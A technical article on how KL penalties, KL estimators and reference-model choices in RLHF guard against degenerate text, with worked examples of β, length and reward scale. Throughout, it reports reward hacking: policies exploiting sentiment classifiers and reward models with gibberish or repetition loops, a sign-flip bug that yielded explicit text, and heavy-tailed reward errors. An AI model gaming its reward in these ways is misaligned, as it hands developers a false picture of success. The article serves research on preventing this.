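# KL Penalties, KL Estimators and Rollout Sampling as Guards Against Degenerate Text in RLHF

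## What the KL penalty is and why it keeps text fluent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its output. A KL penalty lowers the model's reward during this training as its probabilities move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers add the penalty mainly to prevent degenerate text, meaning repetition loops, gibberish, unwanted language mixing or broken format. Whether it works depends on its strength, the formula that estimates the divergence, where the estimate enters the update and how the model samples its training text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF implementations as of 2026, but *Gradient Regularization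 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent recipes omit it.

### The training loop

In Lambert's description, RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect human preferences, train a reward model on them and optimise the language model against the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application at OpenAI, in which labelers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. The reward model was trained on 5,000 of these choices for a simple style task and up to 60,000 for summarisation. It learned to give any prompt and response a single number.

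Once the reward model exists, training repeats one cycle:

1. The training program draws a prompt, x, from a dataset.
2. The policy, π_θ, which is the language model in training, samples a response, y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This response is the rollout.
3. The reward model scores the whole rollout with a number, r(x, y).
4. The reference model, π_ref, which is the frozen copy, computes the probability of each token in the rollout.
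5. An algorithm changes the policy's parameters, θ, so that rollouts with a high reward after subtraction of the KL penalty become more probable.

Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rollouts through this cycle with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common implementations give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the penalty to every token.

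### What reward alone produces

Without the reference model, training would only maximise the average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy would then always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt, because any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the average. The paper calls this distribution collapse. A better reward model would not prevent it, since even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would leave the policy with one answer per prompt. The paper also lists earlier work that met the problem in practice, in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code, where samples lost fluency and variety.

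Real reward models are also imperfect, so y* is likely to be a bad text. A reward model is trained on comparisons between passages that a working language model wrote. It has no data on most other strings of tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense, and it gives some of them high scores by accident. Optimisation then moves the policy towards those strings. The *Training FAQ* in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library warns of texts full of exclamation marks or emojis and, in the worst cases, of high-scoring patterns with no relation to natural language. Automatic judges have similar gaps. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews work in which a language model acting as judge gave a lone colon a high score, and in which structured gibberish let trivial models score well.

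### Reverse and forward KL

Let s stand for the prompt together with the tokens written so far. For one sampled token v, the log-ratio is

log π_θ(v | s) − log π_ref(v | s).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 2.3 nats means that the policy gave the token ten times the probability that the reference model gave it, and a negative log-ratio means that the policy gave it less. The reverse KL at that position is the average of the log-ratio over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

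KL(π_θ(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)) = Σ_v π_θ(v | s) · [log π_θ(v | s) − log π_ref(v | s)].

Single log-ratios can be negative, but this average cannot. It equals zero only when the two models agree on every token.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging that sum over responses that the policy samples gives the reverse KL for sequences:

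KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The KL divergence also equals the sum of the exact per-position divergences along a response, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses this relation to reduce noise in measurement. Trainers estimate the divergence from samples because they cannot enumerate all possible responses.

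Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over the reference model's text instead, so it can penalize gibberish much less. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a million at some point in a sentence, and training raises the policy's probability for it to one half, shrinking the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. The reverse KL at that position is then about 6.2 nats, while the forward KL is only 0.69. If the reference probability were one in a trillion, the reverse KL would rise to 13.1 nats, but the forward KL would stay at 0.69 because the reference model almost never produces the token, which therefore has almost no weight in the forward average.

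If the reference model would choose a token half the time, and the policy's probability of choosing it falls toward zero, the reverse KL approaches 0.69 nats while the forward KL grows without limit. A penalty on reverse KL therefore penalizes nonsense much more heavily than a loss of variety. If a policy produced only a set of responses with a total probability of one in a thousand under the reference model, and kept their relative frequencies, its reverse KL would be only 6.9 nats for the whole response.

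### The objective and its optimum

RLHF with a KL penalty maximises the average of

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

over prompts, where the KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. Its optimum has an exact formula. The derivation below follows *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it assumes that π may be any distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it.

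First, both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one expectation: E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_{y∼π}[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These products do not sum to one over all responses. Let Z(x) be their sum, and define

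π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

which is a proper probability distribution. The expression to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the optimum.

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If β is very small, the factor grows so steeply that the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response, as it would with no penalty, while a very large β makes the factor nearly flat and keeps the policy close to the reference model. At any β in between, a response with a tiny reference probability needs a very large reward before the policy will produce it often.

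The size of that reward follows from comparing two responses, a and b, because Z(x) cancels:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Let a be a string of gibberish and b an ordinary sentence, and suppose the reference model's log-probability for a is 100 nats lower, which makes b about 3 × 10⁴³ times as likely. Under the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, the two are equally likely when (r(a) − r(b))/β = 100. At β = 0.05, this is a reward gap of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. The transition around that point is abrupt. With a gap of 4 units, the gibberish is still about 500 million times less likely than the sentence, and with a gap of 6 it is about 500 million times more likely.

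How hard it is to gain 5 units of reward depends on the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text, so the gibberish would have to score five standard deviations above a sentence of average reward. The calculation also covers only a single string. A million strings, each as improbable as the gibberish and with the same reward as each other, would need a reward gap about 0.7 units smaller to match the ordinary sentence together. The penalty never rules out a text completely, because a language model gives every string a probability above zero.

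Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, which updates a fluent model while keeping much of its spread. They argue that the divergence, more than the reward maximisation, explains why RLHF works. Reward maximisation degenerates without it, whereas methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning obtain comparable results. The argument explains fluency well, but they concede that it does little to help choose settings such as β. The posterior is also an ideal that training only approaches. In one task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward at a given KL. Their policy still fell well short of it after two million rollouts, though longer training largely closed the gap.

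### The algorithms that carry the penalty

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes better-than-expected actions more likely. PPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for a large change in one update. The clip compares the new policy only with the previous one, so RLHF relies on the KL penalty to limit total drift from the reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract this penalty from the reward at each token.

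Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each relative to the others, so it does not need PPO's separate value model. GRPO adds the KL term directly to the loss. One reason to prefer this, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that a penalty accumulated over tokens may limit response length.

### Origins in melodies and molecules

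Sequence models were first trained with the KL penalty to generate music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while minimising deviation from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. Their objective was the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL from the frozen copy. Multiplying this by c gives the modern objective with β = c.

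They also trained a network on the music-theory reward alone. The average log-probability of its notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65, a probability of about 0.026, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions at each step would give. The networks that kept the prior stayed above that level through three million training steps, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

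The music experiment also shows that staying close to a reference model does not correct the reference model's own faults. In the original network's output, 63.3% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. The reward removed this fault by subtracting 100 for each such repetition, while the frozen copy would, if anything, have preserved it. In a second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, the network exploited the reward by repeating "N" or writing long chains of "C", and Jaques and colleagues adjusted the reward by hand to stop it.

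Jaques and others applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The models with KL control still produced plausible language while becoming more polite and cheerful, which the reward favoured.

### Ziegler's gibberish and the flipped signs

In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when fine-tuning a large pretrained language model on human preferences. They explicitly made it part of the task definition. Labelers judged only style, such as whether a continuation was positive and happy, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

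To show what happens without the KL penalty, they trained a policy against a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates whether a text is positive. They printed two continuations for each of three unrelated story excerpts, and all six are the same string, which contains the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment. The samples show both failures that theory predicts for training on reward alone. The policy had collapsed onto one output regardless of the prompt, and that output was nonsense that the classifier scored almost perfectly, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was successful.

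A second run tested whether variety was the missing ingredient. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = −H(π_θ) − E_{y∼π_θ}[log π_ref(y | x)],

where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Penalising the KL therefore encourages spread through the first part and probability under the reference model through the second. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which supplies only the first. The continuations now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), and the score was again about +8.0. For fluency, then, the comparison with the reference model does the work. An entropy bonus has a further weakness in text generation, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out: a policy can raise its entropy simply by writing longer responses.

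With the penalty and a reward model trained on 5,000 human choices, the policy wrote normal sentences. For sentiment, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

In an accident in the same project, the policy learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate very low. A bug introduced by a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues remark that the first flip would usually have produced incoherent text. This makes sense if it reversed the whole penalised reward, from r − β·KL to −r + β·KL, since the policy would then gain by moving away from natural language. The second flip restored the penalty, so training maximised −r − β·KL, which favoured low-rated text that stayed close to fluent English. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the policy soon wrote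 nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

The penalty had worked as designed. It measures only distance from the reference model, not which fluent texts are good, so a working penalty combined with a wrong reward produces well-formed text with the wrong content. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a milder form of this with the signs correct. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a weak automatic judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited the weak one to a similar degree at every setting.

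## Choosing the penalty's strength and the reference model

With a KL coefficient β of 0.02, a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats loses 0.2 units of reward. Developers choose β largely by trial, and published values range at least from 0.0001 to 0.5. Much of this spread comes from differences in reward scale, response length and the way the training code adds up the divergence, so a value copied from another recipe can be much too strong or too weak. The choice of reference model determines which text the policy can write without a penalty.

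### Effects of a larger or smaller β

A smaller β allows a larger divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies with a larger divergence scored higher on a sentiment classifier but produced less natural text. If β is very large, however, the policy learns little from the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports poor results at both β = 0 and β = 2, and the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02.

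The best β also depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β with reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, but with the larger one it was much less sensitive to β. This fits earlier evidence that policies exploit large reward models less easily, so there is less exploitation for the penalty to prevent.

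In the same experiments, the best β depended on the benchmark. The lowest β gave the highest scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, but lowered scores on GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval measured nearly the same thing that training maximised. A developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval alone would have chosen the weakest penalty and not noticed that the model had become worse at mathematics.

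Other settings can obscure the effect of β. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) trained a small Llama model with β = 0 and with β = 0.04, but used a learning rate five times lower in the second case because higher rates made training highly unstable. Comparing the two runs therefore cannot isolate the penalty's effect. A KL penalty also does not always stabilize training. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which trained models to answer questions with a search tool, reports that adding one did not prevent training from collapsing.

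### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

The simplest method is to keep β constant. The final divergence then depends on how training happens to go. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

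e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + K_β · e_t), with K_β = 0.1.

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers it if the divergence is below.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new β is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102. If the measured divergence had been 5.4 nats, the error would have been −0.1 and β would have fallen to 0.099.

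Each update changes β by at most 2%, so one noisy measurement does little harm. This limit also makes the controller slow, since doubling β takes 35 consecutive updates at the maximum increase. Ziegler's style experiments had about 1,950 batches, enough for β to settle if the controller ran once per batch. But if a policy suddenly starts generating high-scoring gibberish, it could produce a lot of it before β rises enough to discourage it.

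*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses a faster rule. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above the target, divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It also keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.15 takes five updates, while Ziegler's rule would need 102.

An adaptive coefficient requires choosing a target divergence instead of β, which is no easier. The controller can also increase drift. If the divergence is below the target because the policy has no more reward to gain, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves. A minimum β, such as the 0.02 in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, limits this.

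KL targets are as hard to compare as coefficients. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment, both over 24-token continuations. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* uses a target of 0.03. This is probably an average per token, because a divergence of 0.03 nats over whole responses could raise the probability of a correct answer by at most about 12 percentage points.

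### Published coefficients

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a smaller KL coefficient, β, for its larger models. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained a model to write proofs that a computer can check, and *Euston* (2026) trained one to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) started with a much larger β and set a target divergence of 3.0.

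| Recipe | β | Where the penalty enters | Reward | Longest response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 | Reward | Learned, variance 1 | 75 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 0.02 | Reward | Learned, mean 0 on human demonstrations | About 1,000 |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Reward | Learned, standardised | – |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Reward | Learned, standardised | – |
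| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Loss | Learned, standardised per prompt | 1,024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 0.001 | Loss | Correctness and format, standardised per prompt | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | 0.02 | Loss | Proof checker, standardised per prompt | 512 |
| *Euston* | 0.001 | Loss | Correctness, standardised per prompt | 16,384 |
| *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* | 0.5 at the start | Reward | Self-generated | 200 |

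A KL coefficient of 0.001 recurs in recent work on reasoning. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used it for a model that solves mathematics problems over many turns. *F-GRPO* (2026) tried 0.001 and 0.01 in a control experiment and found the smaller value better, though its main runs had no KL term. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) used an even lower initial coefficient of 0.0001. *Euston* describes 0.001 as low and notes that a policy with so much freedom could lose general abilities, so the developers had to test for that separately.

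Secondary lists of these settings can be wrong. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives TRL configurations for published methods, incorrectly states that DeepSeekMath does not specify its hyperparameters, and it uses those of DeepSeek-R1 instead. A user who followed it would train with one fortieth of DeepSeekMath's KL coefficient.

### Why reward scale changes the meaning of β

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves β unchanged, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward. Meta standardised its reward scores partly to balance them against the KL term.

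In InstructGPT, the difference between two responses' reward scores is the reward model's estimate of the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. At β = 0.02, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by 0.2, which corresponds to a preference of 55% to 45%. A modest predicted improvement is therefore enough to outweigh the penalty for a substantial change in the text.

GRPO complicates the choice of β by rescaling rewards separately for each prompt. It subtracts the average reward of the prompt's rollouts and divides by their standard deviation, but does not rescale the KL term. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If half the rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a β of 0.04 has the same effect as 0.02 on the original rewards. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24 and the equivalent value is about 0.01.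 The penalty is therefore weaker on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, the reward term vanishes and only the KL term acts on the policy.

### Why response length changes the meaning of β

Divergence accumulates over a response. Suppose that a policy differs from its reference model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, which is about what results if the reference model is evenly split between two tokens and the policy favours one by 60% to 40%. With β = 0.02, the penalties are:

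| | 50 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total divergence | 1 nat | 100 nats |
| Penalty if the reward includes the sum | 0.02 | 2 |
| Penalty if the reward includes the average per token | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

PPO implementations generally use the sum. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL defines the penalty as β times the sum of the per-token divergences in the response. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.0004 per token. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens then scores 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong answer of 50 tokens scores −0.02. Training would then favor short wrong answers over long correct ones. This illustrates the concern in *DeepSeek-R1* that an accumulated penalty may keep responses short.

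Subtracting the per-token average instead stops the penalty from growing with length, but it penalizes local failures only lightly in long responses. Ten nonsense tokens at 10 nats each add 100 nats to the total. In a 50-token response, they raise the average by 2 nats, which adds 0.04 to the penalty at a coefficient of 0.02. In a 5,000-token response, they raise the average by 0.02 nats and add only 0.0004, a hundredth as much.

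GRPO as DeepSeekMath defined it also averages over tokens, but it puts the KL term in the loss and averages the reward term over the same tokens, so dividing by length weakens both equally. Unlike in PPO, each token's KL term covers only that token's divergence. When the penalty is in the reward, the update for an early token also counts the divergence of all later tokens. A β of 0.02 therefore has a different effect in InstructGPT than in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, even if the rewards were the same.

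### The 0-to-10 rule

The *Training FAQ* for TRL recommends keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10. Hugging Face does not say what response length this range assumes, but the example settings on the same page stop generation at 32 tokens. The upper limit is also close to Ziegler's targets of 6 to 10 nats for 24 tokens.

A limit of 10 nats allows an average of 0.31 nats per token in a 32-token response. This is a large change, since wherever the reference model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, the policy could give them 87% and 13%. In a 5,000-token response, the same limit allows 0.002 nats per token, enough to shift an even split to about 53% and 47%. A long response can therefore exceed the limit tenfold, as in the 100-nat example above, with only mild changes to each token's probability.

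Scaling the limit with length does not solve the problem. At 0.31 nats per token, a 5,000-token response could diverge by about 1,560 nats, enough for 150 consecutive nonsense tokens at 10 nats each. For long responses, a developer would need to set the limit from runs with responses of similar length and inspect the text as well as the average. The lower end of the rule holds at any length because the true divergence cannot be negative, so a clearly negative average indicates a problem with the sampling or the estimate.

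### Choosing the reference model

According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, but it can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labelers, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and used the result as both the initial policy and the reference model.

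A base model, which has learned only to predict text, is a less convenient reference because useful behaviour may be rare in its output. Suppose a task requires a particular answer format. If the base model uses the format in 1% of its responses, a policy that always uses it must diverge from the base model by at least 4.6 nats. If the reference is instead a fine-tuned model that already uses the format in 90% of its responses, the minimum is 0.1 nats, so nearly all of the penalty falls on other changes.

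The penalty also preserves faults in the reference model's text, and a stronger penalty preserves more of them. Suppose that 5% of the reference model's responses contain repetition loops. If loops don't affect the reward, the optimal policy produces them at the same rate. If they lower a response's reward by 0.1, the share falls to 0.7% at β = 0.05 but only to 4.1% at β = 0.5.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model trained on several languages, mainly English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed the two. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's multilingual training. A penalty on divergence from that base model gives little protection against a habit the model already has. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The developers made these by sampling responses from R1-Zero, removing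 those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages, and having people and another language model rewrite the rest. They still added a separate reward for keeping to one language.

An easier fix is to lower the reference model's sampling temperature. Before training began, Ziegler and colleagues divided the model's logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities, by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. A token that was a hundredth as likely as the top token becomes about 1/720 as likely at 0.7, and 1/10,000 as likely at 0.5. Because the altered model served as the reference, the penalty on unlikely tokens also increased. The change helps with occasional bad tokens, but it makes a fault more common if it is already the model's most likely continuation.

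### Resetting the reference model

Over thousands of training steps, useful changes can move a reasoning model's policy far from where it started. A fixed reference model would penalise those changes more and more. DeepSeek therefore replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps during R1-Zero's 10,400-step training run, to balance exploration against stability.

Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero. The penalty still discourages large changes within an interval, but it no longer limits the total distance from the original model. The formula for the optimal policy shows how far this can go. If training reached its optimum in the first interval, it would multiply the original probability of each response by exp(r/β). With that policy as the new reference, the second interval would multiply by the same factor again. After n intervals,

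π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β),

which is the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of β/n. For 26 intervals at β = 0.001, the equivalent coefficient is about 0.00004. Real training does not reach the optimum in every interval, so this is a limiting case. It does show that resets weaken the protection against gibberish: after five complete intervals at β = 0.05, the 5-unit reward gap in the earlier example of a gibberish string shrinks to 1.

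The divergences measured within each interval can also add up to less than the total divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model switches language at some point with a probability of 1%, and training raises this to 10% in the first interval and 50% in the second. The divergences at that point are 0.14 and 0.51 nats, which add up to 0.65, but the divergence between the final policy and the original model is 1.61 nats.

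R1-Zero combined a base model as reference, a small KL coefficient and repeated reference resets, so we cannot attribute its language mixing to the resets alone. Developers can also reset the reference by accident, because TRL's PPO trainer copies the policy it receives if they supply no reference model. Starting a new run from a partly trained policy then makes that policy the reference. Whether the reset is deliberate or accidental, developers can measure the full drift from the original model only by keeping that model and computing its probabilities for the new rollouts.

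## Bad text that a correctly measured penalty still allows

A low KL divergence does not guarantee readable text, even if the measurement is exact. According to Lambert, policies tend to produce repeated text, switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong after too much optimisation. The divergence is enormous if a policy answers every prompt with random characters, but it can be below 1 nat if only one response in a hundred is random characters, and about 10 nats if the policy repeats one sentence over and over.

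### Rare gibberish behind a low average

To illustrate, suppose that 1% of a policy's responses are one fixed string of gibberish, and that the rest follow the reference model exactly. The reference model's log-probability for the string is −100 nats. The policy's own is log 0.01, or −4.6, so the log-ratio of a gibberish response is 95.4 nats. For every other response it is log 0.99, or −0.01. The reverse KL is

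0.01 × 95.4 + 0.99 × (−0.01) ≈ 0.94 nats.

This is well below Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats. A policy that always wrote the string for one prompt in a hundred and never for the rest would have nearly the same average, 1 nat.

The developer can't see the gibberish in the average, but the penalty still acts on it. If the penalty is in the reward and β is 0.02, each gibberish response loses 1.9 units, so the string survives only if the reward model overrates it by about that much. An adaptive controller, however, uses only the average. With a target of 6 nats, the average divergence would be too low, so the controller would reduce β, which increases the gibberish's net reward.

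This failure is visible in the tail of the per-response KL. A developer who sorts rollouts by their total log-ratio will find a small group near 95 nats, far from the others, if the sample is large enough to include any. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not containing the string, and a sample of 500 has a 0.7% chance.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out a similar case with a real string. They searched for token sequences that score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The highest-scoring one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama 2-chat, or roughly 10 nats per token if it filled the 133-token limit. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama 2-chat would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of reward. With any β above about 0.002, the penalty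 would exceed that gain. The penalty therefore works well against long strings of random-looking tokens, and the greater danger is bad text that is more probable under the reference model.

### Why repetition loops are cheap

Loops are the clearest example of such text. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a loop a probability of 0.95 and the policy writes the loop with certainty. Each token then adds −log 0.95 = 0.051 nats, so 200 tokens add about 10. If the policy wrote 200 random tokens at 10 nats each, the total would be 2,000. At β = 0.02, the penalties are 0.2 units of reward for the loop and 40 for the random tokens. The loop's penalty is even smaller than the penalty for good prose would be if the policy always wrote the same passage. With an average log-probability of −0.7 under the reference model, a 200-token passage would add 140 nats.

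Measurements suggest that 0.95 is a conservative figure for an established loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had become more likely. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they reached a ceiling, and they rose faster for sentences that were likely at the start. Only 0.02% of the sentences in the training corpus directly repeat the one before, so the model did not simply copy this pattern from its training text.

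Larger models show the effect more strongly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" in the input of a LLaMA model, and the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeated sentences of random tokens also approached a probability of 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for such sentences in their smaller model. A policy can therefore repeat nonsense with little KL penalty after the first copy, which still incurs a large one.

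Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers commonly use as references, on passages repeated up to 200 times. In 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the setting, every token in the last ten repetitions had a probability of at least 0.9. At that level, 200 tokens add at most 21 nats to the KL penalty. In ten of the eleven models, the median log-odds of continuing the loop exceeded 6.5 after 200 repetitions, and 6.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.9985. At that probability, 200 tokens add only 0.3 nats.

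Most of the penalty for a loop comes at the start. If a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.5 per token the first time it recurs and 0.95 after that, the first repetition adds 14 nats and the next nine add 9 nats in total. Some loops also start with a small penalty. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. The text began to repeat in 82% of cases, and in these natural loops the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the first cycles. When they instead induced the same loops by placing two copies of the repeated text in the prompt, the probability started much lower and then climbed. A policy in training is most likely to enter the natural loops, because it samples them even when the reward does not favor them.

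A loop also spreads only if it gains reward, or at least loses none. A reward model that overrates length could reward loops, because repetition is an easy way to add length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions policies that wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

In a plot of per-token KL, a loop appears as a short burst followed by a long stretch near zero. The average over tokens falls as the loop continues, so the response looks better the longer it repeats. Ordinary predictable text can also have a low per-token KL, so the developer has to read the sample or count repeated phrases to confirm that it is a loop.

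One remedy is to make the reference model less prone to repetition before reinforcement learning begins. Xu and colleagues proposed DITTO, a method that trains the model on artificially repeated sentences to multiply each token's probability by a factor λ at every repetition. With λ = 0.5, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.03 after five repetitions, and its penalty would be 3.6 nats instead of 0.1. Xu and colleagues tested DITTO on open-ended writing and summarisation, so its value for a reference model is inferred from these probabilities. The choice of reference matters more for reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* reports little looping in several instruction-tuned models but severe looping in reasoning models, and suggests that training text full of backtracking and reflection encourages it.

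*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) calls increasing model size alone an unsatisfactory answer to looping, because much of the appeal of reasoning models is that even small ones can perform well by writing longer chains of thought.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also study reward models that make rare but extreme errors. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, F̄(x), shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) · F̄(x) grows without limit for every s > 0.

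Their theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean over the reference model's responses. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The theorem does not require X and V to be independent.

The proof takes the rare-gibberish calculation to its limit. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about (c/t) · t = c to the average reward. For large t, the KL divergence is roughly

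(c/t) · log[(c/t)/F̄(t)].

With a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero. The table gives illustrative values for c = 10, so the average gain is at least 10 units in every row.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if F̄(t) = t⁻³ (heavy) | KL if F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
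| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

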